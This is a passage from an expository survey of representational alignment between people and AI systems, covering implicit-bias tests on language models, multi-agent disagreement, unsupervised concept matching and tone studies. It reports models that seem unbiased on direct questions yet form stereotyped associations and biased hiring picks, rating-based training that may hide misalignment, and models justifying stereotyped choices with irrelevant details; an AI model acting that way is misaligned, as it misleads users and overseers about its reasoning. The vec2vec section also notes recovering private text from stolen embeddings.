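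### Why people abandon algorithms after a mistake

The distinction may also help explain why people distrust machines. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Oktar and colleagues suggest that an odd mistake leads people to infer that the algorithm represents the whole problem differently from how they do.

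They give the example of a lender who gets advice from a stranger called Logan. If Logan recommends loans for customers with high credit scores, the lender can infer that he sees the problem similarly. If he prefers customers with low scores, the lender may conclude that he sees it differently, and will discount his advice on other customers too. One wrong answer would justify only a small loss of trust, but misunderstanding the problem could affect all of Logan's advice.

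This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. For example, people may expect machines to be perfect and so be shocked by any error. An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by comparing algorithms that make equally many errors, where some algorithms make errors that people also make and others make errors that no person would. If Oktar and colleagues are right, people should forgive the human-like errors more readily.

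A strange error does not necessarily mean that an algorithm is unreliable. An algorithm that represents a problem differently from a person may represent it better, as in protein folding. The error shows that its representation differs from a person's, but its record of right and wrong answers is better evidence of whether to rely on it.

### Agreeable answers and hidden associations

Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which makes the models more likely to give answers that people approve of. Oktar and colleagues argue that this training reduces divergence but not misalignment, and may even make misalignment harder to find. Divergence is often the first sign that two agents see a matter differently, and a model trained never to say anything objectionable no longer gives that sign. Oktar and colleagues compare this to the "spiral of silence" in politics, where people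 who fear disapproval stop voicing dissent.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden differences in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The details here come from their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They first confirmed that GPT-4 appears unbiased when tested directly. On questions with too little information to decide between members of two groups, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, that the information was insufficient, 98% of the time.

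They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with other ideas. A model receives a mixed list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of home words given to Julia plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets all seven home words and Ben all seven office words, the score is 1. If Julia gets three home words and Ben six office words, it is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means a reversed stereotype.

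In one typical run, GPT-4 assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1. When it sorted school subjects between "boy" and "girl", it assigned five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities to "girl", for a score of 0.43. The preprint reports significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, though the sexual orientation association favoured gay people.

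The researchers also tested decisions by having a model write short profiles of two people and then assign each a role. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a White candidate for an executive job. The models' decisions were less biased than their word associations, but the associations helped predict the decisions. The models refused to answer only about 20% of the time.

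These results show that a model's agreeable answers to direct questions are weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. They are less clear as evidence of hidden misalignment, in part because the word test requires the model to choose one of two names for every word. A model that knows a stereotype might use it only because the task offers no other basis for choosing. The decision tests partly answer this objection, although they also force a choice between two people.

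Second, people have many of the same associations, and the models learned them from text that people wrote. In this respect the models resemble people too closely. What they fail to match is the ideal of equal treatment that most people profess. (GPT-4's pairing of race with unpleasant words was more extreme than people's, so it doesn't match their associations exactly either.)

Later tests suggest that the result depends on how a model produces its answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word test to newer models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the published study and ran each test 50 times.

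| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because the same model ran both with and without reasoning. The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

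Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near words such as "damage", while "restore" often appears near words such as "peace". The models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning did not reduce this. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it lets some models apply what they have learned about stereotypes. If so, the stereotyped associations may still be there and could affect tasks in which the model doesn't recognise a stereotype. Apsel and Jones leave open whether the models are less biased or just score better on this test.

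*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found the same split between direct and indirect tests. Seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

### Disagreement among AI agents

Developers often run several AI agents on the same problem and combine their answers by a vote or a debate. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, argue that this discards useful information when the question involves values. They propose sorting each case by whether the agents reason alike and whether they reach the same conclusion, and then acting as follows:

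- If both the reasoning and the conclusions are similar, accept the answer.
- If different reasoning leads to the same conclusion, accept the answer and keep the different explanations.
- If both differ, look for more context, because the agents may understand the case differently.
- If similar reasoning leads to different conclusions, pass the case to a person, because the agents probably weigh the same considerations differently.

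The researchers tested the sorting on 600 online comments that people had rated for hate speech. They told five agents, all running on the same model, to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent wrote out its reasoning and decided whether to keep or remove the comment. The researchers measured how similar the written reasoning was and compared the four categories with the human raters' level of disagreement, scored from 0 to 1.

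| Reasoning | Conclusions | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Same | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Different | 76 | 0.78 |

The order matches the researchers' prediction, but nearly all of the useful information comes from whether the agents reached the same decision. Human disagreement averaged 0.40 when they did and 0.76 when they did not. Among cases where the agents disagreed, human disagreement was only 0.03 higher when the agents' reasoning was similar than when it was different, although the proposal treats these two categories quite differently.

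Wawer and Chudziak also used the categories to flag the comments on which people disagreed most. This gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the similarity of reasoning alone. They did not test the agents' decisions alone, which might have done just as well.

The last category, similar reasoning with different conclusions, is also uncertain in its interpretation. It resembles the vaccine case, in which two people agree about where vaccines come from but not about mandates. Oktar and colleagues attribute that disagreement to something the researcher didn't measure, which could be either a value or a factual belief. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. Oktar and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models had to say which of two people in an ambiguous story had committed a crime. The models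 favoured stereotyped suspects and then justified the choice with irrelevant details.

### Is misalignment just more divergence?

Oktar and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction depends on how much of a representation researchers measure. If they measured everything relevant to a judgment, two aligned people who reasoned in the same way would have to reach the same conclusion. If they measured only the judgment itself, misalignment and divergence would be identical. Researchers can therefore attribute any case of divergence despite alignment to something they didn't measure, and no single observation could refute that explanation.

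In the vaccine example, people can also disagree about whether vaccines come from research or from the pursuit of profit. That belief counts as part of the representation only because the researcher chose the mandate as the judgment. The same is true of trust in a source. Two people could agree on how similar every pair of institutions is and still disagree about which ones tell the truth, so a similarity matrix might miss the difference that made the two listeners disagree.

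The distinction is still useful if misalignment means a difference that explains many divergences at once. Someone who groups animals by habitat will disagree with someone who groups them by kind about penguins, seals and dolphins. One difference in grouping predicts all of these disagreements, and correcting the answers one by one would miss the cause. A single divergence gives no reason to suspect such an underlying difference.

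### Conflicts of interest and values

Some conflicts involve neither kind of disagreement. Two sisters may want the same house, agree about its price and history, and understand each other's reasons. More evidence or better definitions will not settle their conflict, because they need a way to divide the property.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measure conflicts of this kind in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They define misalignment on a given matter as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. If six of ten neighbours want a playground on a plot of land and four want a car park, that probability is (2 × 6 × 4) / (10 × 9), or 0.53. It would be the same even if all ten had identical concepts of playgrounds and car parks. The score applies to one matter at a time, so two people who disagree about the plot can still agree about other matters,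 such as a school.

Differences in basic values are harder to classify. Oktar and colleagues include moral commitments among the parts of a representation, so a person who puts autonomy first and one who puts public health first would count as misaligned. But each may understand exactly what the other cares about. Calling this a difference in representation obscures that they understand the choice in the same way but want different outcomes. It seems better to treat differences in what people want as a third kind of conflict, which calls for bargaining, a vote or a compromise.

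### Verbal disputes and incommensurable theories

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about words. The parties stop using the contested word, and if they can no longer state anything they disagree about, the dispute was verbal.

Marti and colleagues mention a case that shows how the test works. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of import duty, although botanists class them as fruit. Without the words "fruit" and "vegetable", the two sides would have had nothing to dispute about tomatoes themselves, since both knew that tomatoes grow from flowers and are eaten with dinner. They could still have disputed whether the importer had to pay. The test thus separates the verbal difference from the conflict of interest.

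Chalmers's test works only if both parties understand the substitute words in the same way. The results on "graceful" suggest that people may understand the substitutes differently too, and people who expect two-thirds of others to agree with them have little reason to check. The test may also miss differences that don't depend on a particular word. The child who thinks the tall glass holds more juice would still choose it if nobody said "more".

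Thomas Kuhn described a deeper difference in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), arguing that rival scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning they lack a common vocabulary in which to state all their claims. For followers of Ptolemy, the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. Copernicus's followers counted the Earth as a planet but not the Sun or the Moon. The two sides could not settle their argument by counting the planets, because they differed on which bodies the word referred to and which bodies belonged together.

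Similarity judgments can measure part of this difference, since both sides could point to the Sun, the Moon and Mars and say which were alike. But the method needs items that both sides recognise, so it would work less well for Ptolemy's epicycles, the small circles on which his planets moved, because a modern astronomer has nothing to match them with. Kuhn also held that rival theories bring different standards for what counts as a good explanation, and a similarity matrix for the planets doesn't record those standards.

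## Matching two systems' concepts without a dictionary

The measures described so far require knowing which item in one system corresponds to which item in the other. A researcher comparing a person's similarity matrix with a network's, for example, must know which row of each matrix represents the wolf. Unsupervised alignment matches the items of two spaces using only the internal structure of each space.

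Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky showed in 2002 that two systems' concepts could in principle be matched without a dictionary. Their program, ABSURDIST, received only the similarities among concepts within each system. It considered every possible pairing, and strengthened a pairing when the two concepts were similarly related to other concepts that already seemed to match. A little outside information about which concepts matched helped a great deal. In 2020 Brett Roads and Bradley Love applied the idea to concepts learned from text and from images. They argued that each concept's distinctive pattern of relations in one system recurs in the other, so matching gets easier as the number of concepts grows.

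### Four colours on a wheel

In a made-up example, a person arranges four colours around a wheel whose rim is 14 units long. Red is at 0, orange at 2, green at 6 and blue at 9, and the distance between two colours is the length of the shorter path around the rim. A machine gives the distances between four items labelled only P, Q, R and S.

| Person's colour | Distances to the other three | Machine's item | Distances to the other three |
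|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 5, 6 | P | 2, 4, 7 |
| Orange | 2, 4, 7 | Q | 3, 5, 7 |
| Green | 3, 4, 6 | R | 2, 5, 6 |
| Blue | 3, 5, 7 | S | 3, 4, 6 |

Every colour has a different list, so P must be orange, Q blue, R red and S green. Only this one of the 24 possible pairings reproduces all the distances.

Suppose both systems space the colours evenly. Each colour is then 3.5 from its two neighbours and 7 from the colour opposite, so all the lists are identical. Turning the wheel by a quarter, a half or three-quarters changes none of the distances, and neither does flipping it over, so eight of the 24 pairings fit perfectly. More precise measurements would not help to choose among them. Someone who picked one of the eight at random would get one colour in four right on average, the same as someone who picked from all 24.

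Outside information can help determine which pairing is correct. Knowing that P is red leaves two of the eight pairings, and identifying one of red's neighbours leaves only one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Kaarina Aho and colleagues that measured how much such known matches help. A simulated learner knew the names of some pictures and had to pair two new words with two new pictures. It chose the pairing in which the new words' similarities to known words best matched the new pictures' similarities to known pictures. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning concepts in roughly the order children do worked better than learning them in random order.

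### Three methods

With 93 colours, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match one system's colours to the other's, so no computer can try them all. The main methods differ in how much information they need at the start.

Orthogonal Procrustes needs coordinates in both spaces and a set of known pairs. It first centres each set of points on its average position. The known pairs then fill two matrices, X and Y, with one column for each item, and the method finds the rotation Q (reflections are allowed too) that minimises

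‖X − QY‖².

The best Q can be calculated exactly. It is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XYᵀ. Applying Q to the remaining items in the second space maps them into the first, where each item's nearest neighbour is its proposed match. In d dimensions, d independent pairs fix Q, but with one pair fewer a mirror image fits equally well. Real spaces never match exactly, so researchers use more pairs to average out the errors.

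Bilingual lexicon induction builds a dictionary from two separately learned sets of word vectors, one for each language. It usually starts with a short list of known translations and fits a Procrustes rotation to them. It then adds pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours after the rotation and refits the rotation, repeating until the dictionary stops changing. In 2018 two groups removed the need for the starting list. Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained a mapping until a second network could not distinguish which language a mapped vector came from. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues made a first guess by comparing each word's sorted list of similarities, as in the colour table. But the two languages must have words for largely the same things, an overlap that earlier methods typically relied on, according to *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues,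 2025).

Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport needs only the two tables of distances. It looks for a plan Γ, in which Γ_ik is the weight given to pairing item i of the first system with item k of the second, that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl.

D_ij is the distance between items i and j in the first system, and D′_kl is the distance between k and l in the second. The sum is small when pairs that are close in one system are matched with pairs that are close in the other. In the uneven colour wheel, each pairing has a weight of a quarter, and the right plan gives a sum of 0. Swapping red and orange makes four of the six distances wrong by 2 units each, which raises the sum to 2.

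To find a good plan, a program starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step. It often gets stuck on a plan that no small change improves, so researchers run it hundreds of times and keep the best result. Adding a term that favours spread-out weights makes the search easier. In its standard form, the method must match every item to something, so a concept with no counterpart gets a false match. Researchers have also compared methods of this kind on the tones people use in conversation.

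### What language models know about the senses

Colour has become the main test of these ideas between people and machines. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) started with ordinary correlations between known items. This is the study described earlier, in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated pairs of colours, sounds and tastes.

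The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The correlations for loudness and colour were also high. For pitch and consonants, Marjieh and colleagues could compare two halves of the human raters. The halves correlated at 0.90 and 0.46, so GPT-4 was about as close to people as the data could show. The model also rated notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together, which is how people hear them.

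Each prompt included three real human ratings as examples. The ratings for four domains came from older publications, which may have been in the models' training data. The pitch and consonant ratings were new, so they are better evidence. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but it improved on its predecessors by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour. Most of its information about colour therefore probably came from text.

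### Matching 93 colours blind

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They averaged dissimilarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision, and collected ratings from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available in 2023, which were given the colours only as hexadecimal codes. They then ran the Gromov-Wasserstein search 500 times without colour labels and used the labels only to score the matches, where random guessing would get one colour right on average.

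| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB colour model | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB colour model | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

RGB describes a colour by its red, green and blue light, and LAB is a standard model designed to reflect the differences people perceive. Both models serve as controls, because GPT-4 might have done arithmetic on the colour codes. LAB correlates with people nearly as well as GPT-4 does, yet blind matching between LAB and people fails almost completely. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 captures fine structure that the simple models miss.

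The high score is convincing, since a search without labels would be very unlikely to get 85 colours right by accident. The low scores are harder to interpret, because two identical but symmetrical wheels would also score at chance, and in a nearly symmetrical space a small error could lead the search to a rotated match. GPT-3.5's score understates how well it matched, because the search tended to pair colours with similar ones, which it did not do for LAB.

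The match is also between averages, and it is based on GPT-4's answers, which may not reflect how the model encodes colours internally. A version of GPT-4 that took patches of colour as input instead of codes did slightly worse but gave similar results.

### Colour words in different languages

Languages divide colours differently, so a model might group colours the same way in every language or differently in each. Marjieh and colleagues had English and Russian speakers name 330 standard colour chips from a list of 15 names, and gave GPT-4 the same task in both languages. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 used *siniy* as the main name for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers used them for 29 and 26. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings, GPT-4's English names scored 0.59 against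 the English speakers' names. Names from an earlier laboratory study scored 0.73 against the same speakers' names.

In *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception using Multilingual Online Recruitment*, Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extended this to 2,280 people and 22 languages, and let everyone choose their own words. GPT-4's vocabulary changed with the language. In Vietnamese, for instance, both people and GPT-4 used one word, *xanh*, for at least 140 of the 330 chips, covering greens and blues. But across languages, the number of colour terms people used correlated with the number GPT-4 used at only 0.39. GPT-4 nearly always used more terms, including rarer ones such as "burgundy" and "bronze". Niedermann and colleagues suggest that a model trained mainly on written text does not learn which words people use in everyday talk.

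Languages seem to share a layout inside a translation model. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined 11 basic colour terms in 135 languages in the model NLLB-200. Terms from languages with plenty of data lay closer to the common centre for each colour than terms from languages with little data. However, a translation model learns from matched sentences, so its training encourages a common layout.

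### Newer models and newer tests

Newer studies mostly test naming and association. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed the 330 chips to six small open models. On 111 typical colours, the models agreed with human names 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set, they agreed with two mathematical models of human naming only 64% to 83% of the time, so the disagreement is mainly over in-between colours.

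Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, used a board game in which players link a word to one of 480 colours. They compared 325 people with 162 models that connect images and text. The models did well on foods and plants, but often defaulted to blue for abstract words and popular culture. Spanish speakers tended to choose yellow for "tractor", apparently because of a well-known song.

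In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's associations to choose colours for charts, and people sometimes understood these charts better than ones based on human ratings. A newer model isn't always more human-like. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), models rated how strongly people experience things through each sense. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of the later GPT-4o, and every model differed from people more than people differed from one another. All these tests use known labels, so they don't show whether a newer model would beat GPT-4's 85 colours in a blind match.

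### Translating between machines

Two neural networks can encode the same text in incompatible ways, even if they learned from similar data. In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which describe each item by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors. The anchors are items that both networks have seen, so they still amount to a small dictionary. On the uneven colour wheel, with red and blue as anchors, green becomes (6, 3) and orange becomes (2, 7). Rotating the space doesn't change these numbers, so a component trained on one network's relative representations can work with another's.

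Jha and colleagues removed the anchors with a method called vec2vec. It translates embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent whole passages of text. Small networks called adapters carry each model's embeddings into a common space and back out again, and training pushes them towards several goals at once:

- Translated embeddings should look, to a second network, like genuine ones from the target model.
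- An embedding that goes to the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Texts that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

Removing the second or third goal from one test pair brought its accuracy down to zero.

The researchers trained each translator on two sets of a million embeddings made from different passages. To test it, they translated a passage's embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the target model's embedding of the same passage. Some of the models share a base model (BERT), and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without any translation, so the meaningful results are those for models with different bases. For these, the translator was right 82% to nearly 100% of the time. Gromov-Wasserstein matching got almost none right, although the researchers gave it the actual candidates.

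The translator needs a lot of data, and its training is so unstable that Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run. In one test, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from each model, 81% with only 50,000 from one of them, and 1% with only 10,000. Both sets of passages also came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% on medical records between models with different bases, and from 0% to 72% when translating to or from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text.

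Even an imperfect translator is a security risk. Companies store embeddings of private documents, and someone who stole only the embeddings could translate them into the space of a familiar model and recover part of the content. For some pairs of models, an AI judge found that the reconstructed text revealed information from up to 80% of 50 sampled company emails.

### Do models converge on one structure?

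Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the original hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations of the world converge, whether they learn from text or from images. Their main measure counts how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model match its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Across 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, better language models shared more neighbours with image models.

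Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) found a flaw in some of the evidence. Larger models have more dimensions and more layers. Extra dimensions raise scores such as CKA even when two sets of numbers are unrelated. Extra layers give more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, found a score τ that shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ). If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is about 0.07.

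After this correction, the correlation between language ability and linear CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore restated the hypothesis, in a version they named after Aristotle, to say that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout or exact distances.

A second restatement, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), argues that the earlier comparison mixed up two questions, because the neighbour measure ignores exact distances while the measures of overall layout depend on them. The paper adds a measure of overall layout that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links connecting every item in each model, then counts the links two models share. On the uneven colour wheel,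 the links are red–orange, green–blue and orange–green. This measure also rose with ability. When distances had to agree as well, the rise flattened out, both among neighbours and across the whole layout.

The most serious criticism is that the measured agreement depends on the number of pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may pick the same neighbour in a small collection because it contains no closer match. In a large one, an image model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches it with a caption about the same make. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger number of candidates alone doesn't explain the fall.

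Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, and agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues kept that proportion as the collection grew. Image and text representations thus match on broad categories but not on detail. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. When the researchers measured language models' ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the trend towards closer agreement in better models also levelled off among recent ones.

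These results fit together fairly well because models that learn from different kinds of data agree on roughly which items are close to each other, but much less on exact distances or fine distinctions. Matching many similar items without known pairs requires that finer agreement. Ramidi and Scharp report a study by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues that matched image and language models without any pairs. It achieved up to 100% accuracy on a small problem with ten classes, and 51% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. No comparable result exists for millions of captions.

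Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a common structure but deny that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. It might instead come from the learning methods, the way human brains work, or environments on Earth. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so agreement between models trained on them is weak evidence about what a different kind of mind would learn.

### What a structural match leaves open

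Two systems can have matching structures and still use a concept differently. GPT-4's colours could be matched almost completely to people's using the similarities between them, but GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 colour chips, while people chose it for 15. A similarity matrix records how far apart two shades are, but not where the boundary between two colour names falls.

Deciding what a system's concept refers to takes facts about the world the system deals with, as well as the relations among its concepts. In a thought experiment from the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the clear liquid in the rivers has a different chemical make-up from water. Its inhabitants call it "water", drink it and wash in it. Their concept would match ours in every relation, but their word would refer to a different substance.

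A match also doesn't establish that two systems have similar experiences. Philosophers have long asked whether one person's red might look like another person's green. If colours were as symmetrical as the evenly spaced wheel, such a swap would leave every similarity judgment unchanged. Real colours are less regular, so some swaps would be detectable, but even a perfect match would establish only that the relations between colours are the same. In the study by Kawakita and colleagues, GPT-4 matched people with typical vision on 85 colours, while people with red–green colour blindness matched them on seven. It would be strange to conclude that a program reading hexadecimal codes has colour experiences closer to those of people with typical vision than a colour-blind person has.

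### How much agreement a joint task needs

For many purposes, these questions do not need to be answered. Mastrogiovanni (2026) argues in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* that robots working together need to resolve only the differences that could change the outcome of their task.

The main example is a hand-off between two robots. One estimates a moving object's distance and speed, while the other directly estimates the time until the object arrives. Suppose that at 2 seconds the first robot estimates that the object is 6 metres away and approaching at 2 metres per second. It therefore predicts that the object will arrive at 2 + 6/2 = 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, the second robot estimates that the object will arrive in 2 more seconds, which is also at 5 seconds. The robots use different representations, but both give the same arrival time.

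Agreement is enough if the robots only have to move at the same moment. But if they have to catch the object, and it arrives at 6 seconds when both estimated 5, both will move a second early. Comparing their estimates can't reveal the error, because an error they share creates no difference between them. They need one outside observation, such as the object passing a landmark at a known time.

Mastrogiovanni writes the condition as Ω(q) ⊆ [q]. Here q is the robots' pair of estimates, Ω(q) is the set of all pairs they could not distinguish from q by communicating with each other, and [q] is the set of pairs that would lead to the same result in the task. When the first set lies inside the second, the robots need no further alignment. The theory also gives the minimum number of outside observations each task requires, which is zero for moving together and one for the catch. So far the argument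 rests on mathematics and two versions of this simple scenario. A robot applying the condition would also need to know in advance which errors its task can tolerate.

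## Conversation: tone and mutual understanding

People coordinate mostly by talking, and a listener has to judge how a remark is meant as well as what the words mean. "You're early" can sound pleased, surprised or annoyed. Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, compared the tones that people and GPT-4 find in sentences. By tone they mean a speaker's manner and attitude.

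### A chain of sentences and tones

Earlier studies usually used tones and sentences that researchers had chosen. A tone the researchers left out can't appear in the results, and a tone will look rare if few of the sentences suit it. Huang and colleagues let participants supply both. One participant read a sentence and named its tone with an adjective. A different participant saw only that adjective and wrote a sentence in that tone, a third named the tone of the new sentence, and so on. In total, 955 people completed 90 chains of 100 steps each, producing 4,500 sentences and 4,500 tone labels. GPT-4 did the same task with nearly identical instructions.

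The procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method for estimating how often two things occur together. Naming a sentence's tone draws from P(tone | sentence), and writing a sentence with a given tone draws from P(sentence | tone). If a chain alternates between these steps for long enough, each sentence-tone pair will appear as often as it does in the population's joint distribution, wherever the chain started.

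A made-up population with two sentences and two tones shows how this works.

| | Grateful | Annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks a lot" | 50% | 10% |
| "Late again" | 0% | 40% |

Suppose every chain starts at "annoyed". One writer in five produces a sarcastic "Thanks a lot", and five readers in six call that sentence grateful, so in one round 1/5 × 5/6, or 17%, of the chains move to "grateful". Chains at "grateful" move back to "annoyed" at the same rate. The share of "grateful" labels rises to 28% after two rounds, 43% after five and 49% after ten, close to the true 50%.

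The method assumes that one stable mix exists, although a different person took each step. It also samples the tones that come to mind in an experiment, which may differ from the tones people use at work or at home.

### How varied the tones were

People's labels were far more varied than GPT-4's. The entropy of people's labels, which measures how unpredictable they are, was 5.48 bits, compared with 3.10 for GPT-4's. These figures are equivalent to about 45 and nine equally common tones, respectively. The frequencies of people's and GPT-4's labels correlated at only 0.39.

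| Rank | People's labels | GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grateful (4.0%) | excited (24.7%) |
| 2 | excited (2.8%) | grateful (10.8%) |
| 3 | happy (2.6%) | concerned (6.8%) |

Part of this gap comes from comparing many people with a single model. The 955 people, all native English speakers in the UK, each had their own vocabulary, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is less varied than any one of them. The researchers also used only one prompt and one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

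### Forty tones on one map

The researchers then combined the 24 most common tones from people with the 24 most common from GPT-4. Only eight were on both lists, which left 40 tones. A new group of 275 people rated how strongly each of 80 sentences expressed each tone, and GPT-4 did the same. Half the sentences came from people and half from GPT-4. Including two smaller experiments, the study involved 1,339 people, 33,370 human judgments and 29,900 GPT-4 queries.

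Each tone had a list of 80 average ratings from people and another from GPT-4. Two tones counted as similar if their lists correlated. The similarity matrices for people and GPT-4 correlated at 0.81, probably in large part because both separated pleasant tones from unpleasant ones.

People and GPT-4 differ more on some words than on others. Their lists correlated at 0.89 for both "joyful" and "pleased", but at 0.49 for "reflective", 0.46 for "apologetic" and 0.30 for "proud".

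Huang and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to put all 80 lists on one map. Its main direction runs from pleasant to unpleasant, and "proud" lies nearer to neutral for GPT-4 than for people. GPT-4's "pleased" was the nearest match for people's "grateful", "joyful" and "happy", and people's "angry" was the nearest match for GPT-4's "irritated", "annoyed" and "disappointed". These tones have very similar ratings, so small errors could change which match is nearest.

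The finer geometry of the map is less certain. The paper's main text gives 0.88 for the agreement between people and GPT-4 on the pleasant direction, but its appendix gives −0.69.

### A test for matching methods

People and GPT-4 rated the same sentences, so the researchers knew how similar each human tone was to each GPT-4 tone. They used these known similarities to test three of the methods for matching concepts without a dictionary. Each method used only the similarities among human tones and among GPT-4 tones to estimate the similarities between the two sets.

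| Method | Correlation with the true similarities | Nearest matches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual lexicon induction | 0.81 | 66% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.56 | 39% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | 0.54 | 34% |

Gromov-Wasserstein matching came last, although it had paired 85 of 93 colours between people and GPT-4. Tones may be harder to match because they form two tight clusters, so swapping two near-synonyms changes few of the distances. For tones, however, the researchers adapted their code from work on a related method, Wasserstein Procrustes, so the low score may not apply to the method used in the colour study.

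### Tone in newer models

The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Later studies have measured sentiment and style instead of repeating the chains, and most still find a narrow, positive range. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that models' chats were more positive than recorded human chats. Two reasoning models were less positive than the others, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, came closest to people. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept an unexpectedly positive tone even in texts meant to express anger, fear or sadness. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied more.

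Giving a model a persona changes its style more easily than its tone. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), AI comments averaged 79 words without personas and 36 or 37 with them, while people's averaged 34. Even with personas, the AI comments were more positive and less toxic than people's. Raising the temperature may not help much either. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models with people's norms for expressing emotion in different cultures, a higher temperature made answers only marginally more diverse.

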